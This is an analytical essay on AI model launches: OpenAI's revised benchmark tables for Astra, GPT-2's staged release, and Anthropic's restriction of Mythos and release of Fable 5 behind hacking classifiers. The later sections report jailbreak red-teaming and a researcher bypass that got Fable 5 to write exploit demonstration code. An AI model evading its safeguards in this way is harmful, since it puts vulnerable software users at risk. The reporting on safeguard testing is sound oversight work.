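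A Filipino translation of OpenAI's post, saved on September 10, fits the same account. Its introduction still gives the ARC-AGI-3 score as 99%, which is 98.6% rounded, and also rounds Astra's 97.6% in mathematics to 98%. The translator may have worked from the earlier draft.

Because of the switch, OpenAI's post combines the score from one run with the human comparison from another. The post quotes ARC Prize's president on Astra beating the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that result comes from the run at max effort. The two runs were so close that this hardly matters.

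OpenAI may also have removed a caveat about the same benchmark, which would matter more. A Hacker News reader quoted the post as saying Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the harness OpenAI used for Astra, instead of the 7.8% in the table. An OpenAI employee in the same thread agreed that the two models' scores weren't directly comparable, gave the same rough estimate, and said a footnote covered this. The footnote in the September 5 copy doesn't mention Sol.

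Another reader had quoted the footnote about an hour earlier, also without the estimate, so OpenAI could have added the estimate afterwards and then deleted it, or the first reader could have found it somewhere else. If OpenAI did delete it, that was arguably a worse change than any in the table, because readers would have learned from it that much of the apparent improvement came from the harness.

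### Two reasons for one number

OpenAI did publish a reason for one changed score, Sol's result on the Chrome test. On September 4, it told Fortune that it was considering changing the score from 11.5% back to 5.5% because the higher score reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy for Sol.

By the next day, OpenAI had changed the score back to 5.5%, but with a different explanation. In a footnote, it called the 5.5% "an artifact of the 300-turn limit in the benchmark" and said that customers using the max setting would not face this limit. The 5.5% score is the better guide to what a customer gets from Sol if the first explanation is right, but the 11.5% score probably is if the second is right.

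Both explanations could be true if the two runs differed in reasoning level as well as number of turns. This is possible, since OpenAI says only that it got the 11.5% at "similar settings". It kept the lower score, which makes Astra look better, in the table and put the higher one in the footnote. A careful reader can at least find both numbers and a reason for the difference, which isn't true of any other score that changed. But OpenAI did not say in the footnote that it had briefly published the other figure.

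### Mathematics and health

Chance could explain some of the changes in the math scores. FrontierMath Tier 4 appears to have only 41 problems, since every score in OpenAI's table except Sol's 83.0% matches a whole number of correct answers out of 41 (34 correct would be 82.9%). If so, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32, then 34, then 36 again. The gap between 36 and 32 is only about 1.2 standard errors for two independent runs, so an honest second run could easily have produced it.

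It isn't clear that there was a second run, though. Forlini notes that companies usually take their rivals' scores from published leaderboards, and OpenAI gives no source for Fable 5.1's score on this test. If OpenAI copied the number, its changes came from choosing a different published result or from a copying mistake. Randomness in the model's answers wouldn't explain why OpenAI changed the score twice.

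OpenAI says it tested the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both gained between one and two points, which suggests a common cause, such as a change in grading. Part of Fable 5.1's gain may come from Opus 5, because Fable 5.1's score includes some of Opus 5's answers. Astra was ahead in both versions, so the correction did OpenAI little harm, but a company that only wanted to flatter its own model would have left the old scores in place.

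### Could chance have halved the hallucination rate?

The most striking change was in Astra's hallucination rate, which fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true. This test seems to cover only false statements about the model's own abilities, such as claiming to have used a tool that it doesn't have. OpenAI's post calls it a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate what it can do, which matches rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. With the temporary figures, Astra would have been almost five times less likely to do so.

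The rate is therefore a poor measure of how often Astra gets facts wrong. TNW reported that Artificial Analysis measured a 51% hallucination rate for Astra on its own knowledge test, down from 92% for the previous model.

OpenAI told Fortune that most scores have noise of "a few percentage points". Noise that large might explain the 2.2-point change, but it would also make the 4.2% rate almost useless, since the true rate might be 1% or 7%.

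Whether chance is a good explanation depends on the number of test items. For two independent runs with *n* items each and error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

With 500 items, this is √(0.042 × 0.958/500 + 0.02 × 0.98/500), or about 1.1 percentage points. The drop of 2.2 points is then 2.0 standard errors. The same calculation works for Sol, whose rate fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same revision:

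| Items in each run | Astra's change, in standard errors | Chance of a gap at least this large | Sol's change, in standard errors | Chance of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 37% | 0.6 | 52% |
| 500 | 2.0 | 4% | 1.4 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | less than 0.01% | 2.9 | 0.4% |

Chance could explain the changes if the test had 100 items, but if it had 2,000, something about the test must have changed between the two results. If both runs used the same questions, scores would vary less between them, so chance would be a weaker explanation than the table suggests.

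OpenAI did not give the number of test items in Astra's system card, so outsiders could not tell which row applied. It did give counts for other tests in the same card, including 54,218 simulated coding tasks and 1,810 attempts to trick the model with hidden instructions. The scores provide only limited evidence of the missing number. A single run of 100 right-or-wrong questions can't produce 4.2%. All four hallucination rates would be whole numbers of errors on a 500-item test (21, 61, 10 and 47), but after rounding they would fit many other test sizes too.

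The second change is easier to judge because it returned both rates to exactly their earlier values. A fresh run would be very unlikely to reproduce both to the decimal, so OpenAI almost certainly restored the old results. That would mean it had decided the new ones were wrong or didn't belong in the table, but it has not explained why.

The scores may have changed because OpenAI used a different effort setting, as with ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's rule of reporting "the maximum at any effort" is ambiguous for a test where a lower score is better, since the maximum could mean the best result or the highest error rate. Two teams could have read the rule differently. A change of grader would also explain why both models improved together.

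### The dispute over selective re-running

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, suspected a less innocent reason for the change. They told Forlini that a company can re-run its tests very quickly and that doing so is "better for their marketing". People in the industry call this benchmaxxing, which means repeating a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Reuel and Hardy also complained that the system card had "barely any details" about the hallucination test.

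Repeating a test and reporting the best run improves the result only modestly unless the test is small. The best of five runs is, on average, about 1.2 standard errors better than a typical run. On a 500-item test where Astra's true rate was 4.2%, that would lower the reported rate to about 3.2%. To reach 2% by luck, OpenAI would have had to choose from a hundred or more runs, though a handful would have been enough on a 100-item test. Changing the test conditions is much more effective, because one new setting or grader could have halved the rate in a single run.

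The charge that OpenAI selectively re-ran tests doesn't explain why it published a better hallucination rate for Sol, doubled Sol's score on the Chrome test, or raised two of Anthropic's scores. OpenAI may have chosen the better run to get the extra 0.2 points in coding, but that gain is too small to persuade any customer.

An OpenAI spokesperson defended the changes as "fixes" meant to make the numbers represent the company's "best estimate of available model performance". But OpenAI's own rule is to publish the maximum, and a best estimate of how a model performs is closer to an average. And if the fixes were correct, OpenAI had no reason to reverse so many of them within two days.

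Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised by the changes. He told Forlini that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch, usually because of "final launch logistics". This explanation fits the change to ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI made before publishing. It fits the other changes less well, because OpenAI had already published the first set of scores at 2 p.m. and was still editing after the post went back up. Chen also wants companies to explain what changed about a test whenever they revise its score, so researchers can interpret the new number.

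The most likely explanation is a disorganized launch. Different teams at OpenAI run different tests and send their results to a central team, which publishes them. If several teams send late updates and someone uses the wrong file, scattered scores will move in both directions and some changes will be quickly reversed, much like what happened here. OpenAI has made conspicuous mistakes at a launch before. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* describes a chart in the 2025 video that had bars of equal height for scores of 69.1% and 30.8%. The 69.1% belonged to o3, an earlier OpenAI model, so the mistake made GPT-5 look like a bigger improvement on o3 than it was.

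But this is a judgment about what is likely, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its records of each run, including the date, the settings and the number of items. If the records show ordinary mistakes, OpenAI could answer Reuel and Hardy this way with little effort.

### The system card's change log

OpenAI explains changes in a log at the top of Astra's system card, which had six dated entries by the end of September. In the September 22 entry, it attributes the change in Astra's HealthBench scores to "a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations". Astra's corrected score on HealthBench Professional is 64.7%, up from 63.4% in the launch post. Sol's score stayed at 60.5%, so Astra's lead over Sol grew from 2.9 points to 4.2.

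This correction favored OpenAI, but the company announced it, dated it and gave a cause. HealthBench Professional is a public test, so outsiders with access to Astra can check the new score. However, OpenAI did not describe the misconfiguration or keep the old scores beside the new ones, so readers have to go to the launch post to work out how much the score changed.

Some of the other logged changes made the card less flattering. On September 9, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a test in which Astra never misbehaved does not establish that it would behave well elsewhere. The same day, it removed a chart from a section on how often Astra reasons about being graded or monitored, "to reduce confusion". The log mentions the chart but doesn't show what was in it. OpenAI handled its September 22 revision of some alignment tests better, leaving the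 original results in place, adding a note, and putting Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

The launch post had no such log, even though many more customers and journalists were likely to read it than the card. OpenAI kept editing the post after Fortune's article. On September 5, it listed a FrontierMath score of 87.8% for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. The Filipino and Latvian versions saved on September 10 listed 90.2%. The change amounts to one more correct answer on a 41-problem test and favors Anthropic, but OpenAI again left no note explaining it.

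## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show?

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 and said it would not publish the full version because people might misuse it. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons. OpenAI published the full version nine months later.

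Given the opening of a news story, GPT-2 could continue it for a page or more, with invented quotations, though it usually needed a few tries and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who downloads them run and modify a model without its developer knowing. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, pointed out that AI researchers in 2019 were usually very open about sharing weights.

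GPT-2 came in four sizes, which OpenAI measured in parameters (the number of weights). A larger model of the same design usually writes better. OpenAI published the sizes in order:

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes |
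| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million, and later corrected them.

### What OpenAI wrote and what the headlines said

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and said it was withholding the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The applications it listed were fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

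The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press, not from OpenAI's announcement. On the day of the announcement, The Guardian's *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release* attributed the idea to the model's "creators". The next day, the Independent published an article by Cockburn (2019) under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, without the "may be". Neither article quotes anyone at OpenAI using the phrase. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a similar headline "overwrought".

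The phrase is a roughly accurate summary of what OpenAI did in February, since the company withheld a model because of its possible dangers, but it leaves out OpenAI's doubts and the time frame. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the technology could serve propaganda "if this technology matures—and I'd give it one or two years". Clark was at least as worried about future text generators as about GPT-2.

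OpenAI shares some responsibility for the headlines. It let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement but gave most researchers no access, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained about. Journalists who have just tried a model the public can't use are likely to write about how dangerous it is.

When the full model came out, the headline of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) made it sound like a reversal. The release contradicted earlier headlines more than it contradicted anything OpenAI had written. However, OpenAI's own account slightly overstates how much was planned from the start. Its November post, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, said the company had "continued with our original staged release plan". The February announcement contained no such plan, only the promise of a discussion,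 and OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in a May update. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described that update as a revised stance, which seems right.

### How a staged release is meant to work

Developers release a model in stages to gain time. They publish a weaker version, watch what people do with it, and use what they learn to decide about the next one. Meanwhile, other researchers can test the model for bias and build detectors, and the public can get used to the possibility that a computer wrote what they are reading.

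OpenAI combined the staged release with early access for selected partners. Four research organizations studied the full model before it was published. OpenAI also published about 250,000 sample texts for each model size and setting, so that everyone else could train detectors on the output of models they couldn't run.

OpenAI's Miles Brundage defended the caution by pointing out that a full release is "irreversible", according to The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), a repost of an article from The Verge. A developer can still publish the weights after a delay, but it can't take them back once they are out. This is a good reason to wait even if harm is fairly unlikely, as long as waiting has few drawbacks.

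A delay only helps, though, if nobody else publishes an equivalent model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, first offered the model through a hosted service, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

GPT-2 stayed secret longer partly because other groups cooperated. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported in August 2019 that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had published a full-size model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back the larger versions of Grover, a similar model. But Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate, soon released an open recreation of GPT-2, and by November others had released larger language models.

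Deciding what should stop the next stage is also difficult. In May OpenAI listed the factors it was considering, including how easily people could use each model size, how soon others might replicate it, and any evidence of misuse. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could still change its plan to publish the full model. It didn't say how much misuse or what kind of finding would be enough, so outsiders could not have predicted its decision from the evidence.

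### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI published its findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* in August 2019 and updated the paper that November. It searched publicly accessible forums for misuse and found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. These people seemed to have little technical understanding, and OpenAI thought press coverage had attracted them, which would mean that its warning had created some of the interest it was worried about.

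Forum monitoring is unlikely to reveal what a government or a well-run criminal group is doing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated attackers could build their own copy of the model.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University surveyed readers to find out how convincing GPT-2's text was. In the results OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and picked some of them, to imitate how a disinformation team might work. The result is therefore better evidence about people using GPT-2 as a tool than about a program that posts thousands of articles unchecked.

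A later survey compared model sizes, with 200 respondents for each. On a scale of 10, the average credibility score was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 would be

√(2²/200 + 2²/200) = 0.2

The 0.19 gap between the two largest models could then easily be due to chance, but the 0.65 gap between the two middle sizes probably could not.

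OpenAI said the small step from the 774-million-parameter model to the full model made it more inclined to publish the full one. That is reasonable if the smaller model was safe to publish. But the argument compares each version only with the one before it, so a developer could use it to justify a series of small steps that add up to a large one. In the August post releasing the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI had said that the Cornell results and research on Grover made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

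The Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small set of chosen texts) on four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The models could then write propaganda for each. The test showed that such misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group had tried it or would have gained much from it.

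The results on detection were the least reassuring. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and OpenAI said this wasn't good enough to use alone. Suppose a website receives 10,000 comments, of which GPT-2 wrote 100, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 495 genuine comments, so about five out of six flagged comments would be genuine. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, the detector would catch nearly all the fakes and wrongly flag about ten comments.

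By November, OpenAI knew that readers found the text credible, that extremists could adapt the model, and that detectors weren't good enough. It released the full model because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, the model was only slightly more convincing than the one already public, and others had published larger models. It also wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. These were reasonable grounds, but OpenAI had not solved the problems it warned about.

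### The objections

Many researchers thought OpenAI staged the release for publicity. GPT-2 used known methods on a larger scale, so they saw no need for secrecy. OpenAI did get attention, and it ended its February announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But it also risked criticism from researchers it might have wanted to hire, and it hedged its reasons more than it would have needed to for publicity. The available documents don't show how much the prospect of attention influenced the decision.

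VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that other researchers could not fully verify OpenAI's results without the full model. Cohen argued that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models are the best tools for detecting their own text. OpenAI's findings partly support this, since its detectors became more accurate and robust when it trained them on output from larger models. OpenAI answered part of the objection by publishing sample texts in May, but that was three months after it announced GPT-2.

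In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in the magazine The Gradient, Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which did less damage than people feared because everyone learned that photographs could be fake. Zhang also argued that OpenAI's samples were too incoherent to misuse, but admitted in a correction that the article had linked to the wrong page of raw samples and that the right ones were much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked examples.

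An opposing essay in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that short comments were a greater concern than long articles. When someone flooded a US regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the nearly identical wording exposed them. GPT-2 could have written a different comment each time at almost no cost. Public awareness helps less here than with a faked photograph, because a reader who knows that some comments are fake still can't tell which ones, and may start to ignore the genuine ones too.

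EFF objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor privately, waits for a repair, and then publishes. GPT-2 had no vendor to make a repair and, in February, no publication date. EFF concluded that OpenAI should share the model with academics. Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, used the same difference to argue nearly the opposite, that the case for openness is weaker for a model like GPT-2 than for a software flaw. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because they can usually fix it, but they can't fix people's tendency to believe what they read.

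EFF's stronger objection was that OpenAI had judged its own work. The company had published a list of possible harms without a detailed assessment, so outsiders could not check whether those harms justified the secrecy. The later partnerships helped, but OpenAI chose the partners and kept the final decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report.

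Clark told critics that the field would one day need precedents for handling much more powerful AI, and that somebody had to create the first one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay did little for GPT-2 because the work was easy to replicate, but agreed that it might be useful as a precedent.

### Why a quiet release proves little

The lack of a disaster after OpenAI published GPT-2 does not prove that the warning was a false alarm, although people often call it one. A successful warning can also be followed by no disaster, because people have had time to prepare, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

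Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the delay was needless and that it was useful. If it was needless, a quiet outcome was almost certain, say 95%. If it was useful, a quiet outcome was also likely, say 80%, because preventing harm was the point. After seeing no harm, this person should raise the probability that the delay was needless from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

The period after November 2019 is somewhat better evidence of how dangerous GPT-2 was. Anyone could download the full model, and detectors were still inadequate, so preparation is a weaker explanation for the lack of visible harm. GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than the headlines implied. That doesn't make the caution unreasonable, because OpenAI had to decide in February without knowing how people would use the model, and waiting only delayed researchers' access to one text generator by some months.

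### GPT-2 in the arguments of 2026

The phrase "too dangerous to release" returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In *The AI Mythos* (2026), the media critic Jim Naureckas quoted a columnist for The Ringer who called the claim a move the industry had made before. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* treated Anthropic's warning as better supported than OpenAI's, but it also wrote that OpenAI had "declared" GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", putting quotation marks around words that had come from headlines.

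In June, after Anthropic sold a model of the same class to the public, Gary Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* accused the company's leaders of "running literally the same play for seven years: scare, hype [...] and (eventually) release". Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the 2019 announcement. It had seven authors, and Dario Amodei says on his website that he led GPT-2's development.

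But Marcus also calls the announcement the "too dangerous to release blog post", a phrase that doesn't appear in it. The Guardian quoted Dario Amodei only on the size of the model and its training data. Clark is an author of the May update that introduced the staged release, but neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei is. The documents therefore support the claim that Anthropic's leaders helped announce that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for fear of misuse. They don't show that Dario Amodei called it too dangerous to release, or that anyone planned the sequence as a marketing technique.

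The two cases also differ in what "release" meant. As a commenter on Hacker News (2026) pointed out, OpenAI was deciding whether to publish GPT-2's weights, which it eventually did. Anthropic sells access to models that run on its own computers, where it can add safeguards, watch for misuse and cut customers off, so it could let the public use a model while thinking it too dangerous to publish its weights.

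People disagreed about whether caution was more justified for GPT-2 or for Anthropic's Mythos. In another Hacker News discussion, *GPT-2: Too Dangerous To Release (2019)*, one commenter thought caution had been fairer in 2019, when nobody knew what fluent text generators would do to society, and called the warning about Mythos a marketing gimmick. The Decoder had argued in April that the case for caution was stronger with Mythos, because OpenAI had mostly described what people might do with GPT-2, while Anthropic could point to specific flaws that Mythos had found in widely used software.

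## Did Anthropic contradict itself by restricting Mythos and then releasing Fable 5?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at hacking. Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on sale to the public. To critics, Anthropic seemed to have dropped its warning as soon as it had a product to sell.

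### What Anthropic said in April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the restriction. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software, as would more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

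Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that it had decided against a general release "largely due to these capabilities". It added in a footnote that its safety framework, from which it had recently dropped a pledge to pause development, did not require the restriction. Anthropic therefore gave up sales that its own rules would have allowed. But because the decision was voluntary, outsiders had no published threshold for judging when the restriction should end.

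Anthropic wrote in the announcement, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available," but said its "eventual goal" was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". That required safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which Anthropic planned to try first on a less risky Opus model.

Anthropic's researchers gave a second reason for the restriction in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They wanted defenders to start securing important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available".

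Anthropic had ruled out releasing Mythos Preview but set a condition for releasing other models like it. Press summaries left much of this out. In April, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic had announced no plans for a commercial release, which was true of Mythos Preview but omitted the eventual goal of releasing similar models. In June, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had "initially deemed Mythos-class models too dangerous to release". Anthropic's announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", and neither does OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement.

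Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* opened with a similar contrast, saying that in less than three months Anthropic had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version. But the article later noted that Anthropic had tied wider access to better safeguards from the start.

### One model in two forms

Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models describes a new model that the company released in two configurations. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra safeguards, went to everyone. Anthropic could therefore say that it never released Mythos Preview to the public, but this would be a weak defense because the new model was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

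The important difference was the classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. For hacking, a small detector monitors Fable 5's internal activity in every conversation. When it flags something, a second language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block Fable 5 from answering. If it does, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

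Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. Another is aimed at people building advanced AI, who at first were not told when it limited Fable 5. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. It also admitted that it had set the classifiers in a way that blocks some harmless requests, and that most biology and chemistry questions would go to Opus 4.8 for now.

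Anthropic's own tests give an idea of what the classifiers withhold. These are the scores of three models with their safeguards off:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for Firefox flaws | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress toward taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding a flaw that crashes a program, without clues | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
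| CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to make a program do something it shouldn't. When the classifiers work, someone who asks Fable 5 for an exploit gets only Opus 4.8's abilities, which in the Firefox test means a success rate of about 9% instead of nearly 90%. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns. The safeguards make much less difference to finding vulnerabilities, because Opus 4.8 is already good at that.

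Anthropic also seems to have taken the intermediate step it promised in April. It notes in the launch post that Opus 4.6 had no safeguards to block hacking requests, and it compares Fable 5's protections with those of two later Opus models, 4.7 and 4.8.

### How well the safeguards held

Before the launch, Anthropic paid outside hackers to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, the hackers found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks. An outside partner tried harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

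Anthropic wrote that "it is likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks." It meant the safeguards to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they did damage at scale. But in the launch post, it also described its April condition as safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". That is stricter than what it had written in April, and harder to reconcile with its admission about jailbreaks.

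The 1,000 hours are less reassuring than they sound. Suppose that skilled attackers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability of finding none in 1,000 hours is then

e^(−1000*r*)

This falls below 5% only if *r* is greater than about 0.003, or one jailbreak every 330 hours. Higher rates are therefore unlikely, but the test result is consistent with both one jailbreak in 500 hours and one in a million hours. A hundred people working full time would put in 4,000 hours in a week. Anthropic said it and its partners had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, which lowers the upper limit on *r* somewhat, but the company still depended on monitoring to catch whatever the testers had missed.

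Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration.

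Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and not the exploit code. The company said the government had given it no details in writing, so it may not yet have known all the facts.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government trusted its users. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's count, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile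 truce".

Most of what is known about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play it down. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If its account is right, the Amazon researchers got past the safeguards without reaching the abilities that had worried Anthropic in April.

In April, Anthropic advertised finding vulnerabilities as half of the danger, but in June it described the same skill as routine. Before the dispute, however, it had said that exploits worried it more. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) said Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. The April technical post had also called Opus 4.6, which was already public, "extremely competent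 at finding vulnerabilities".

### Was the danger exaggerated?

If Mythos Preview was never very dangerous, the safeguards matter less, and Anthropic's mistake was the warning. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities and its ability to find them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the difference between the two models is uncertain, but Mythos Preview was almost certainly ahead of the trend.

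Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, a large but temporary lead. On that trend, a model with its abilities would have arrived around November 2026. Restricting it could give defenders a head start of several months before other developers caught up, but couldn't keep such abilities from spreading for long.

The index isn't fully independent of Anthropic, because one of the benchmarks behind Mythos Preview's lead, a test of attacks on cryptocurrency contracts, is Anthropic's own. But much of the lead comes from outside benchmarks and the AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

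The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview appears to have caused the increase, but Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand searches of the operating system OpenBSD, which yielded several dozen findings. At that rate, $100 million would pay for 5,000 such campaigns.

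AISLE, a security startup, says even small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. This is some evidence that the skill was already common, although recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. The results in Anthropic's table fit Epoch AI's distinction. Mythos Preview exploited the Firefox flaws eight times as often as Opus 4.8, but found a flaw that crashes a program only 1.25 times as often.

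The Glasswing partners were impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. But Anthropic had chosen the partners and was giving them free use of the model, which may have made them less critical.

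The first Mythos scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, found a single low-severity problem, according to lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Epoch AI reports that there were also four false positives, and quotes Stenberg as seeing no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

Others replied to Stenberg that curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. The result is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview added little where people had already searched hard with AI, but weaker evidence about software that nobody had examined so carefully. The first scan also wasn't exhaustive. In November, Anthropic's scanner for open-source software reported 45 suspected vulnerabilities in curl, though it rated 44 of them low severity and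 one medium.

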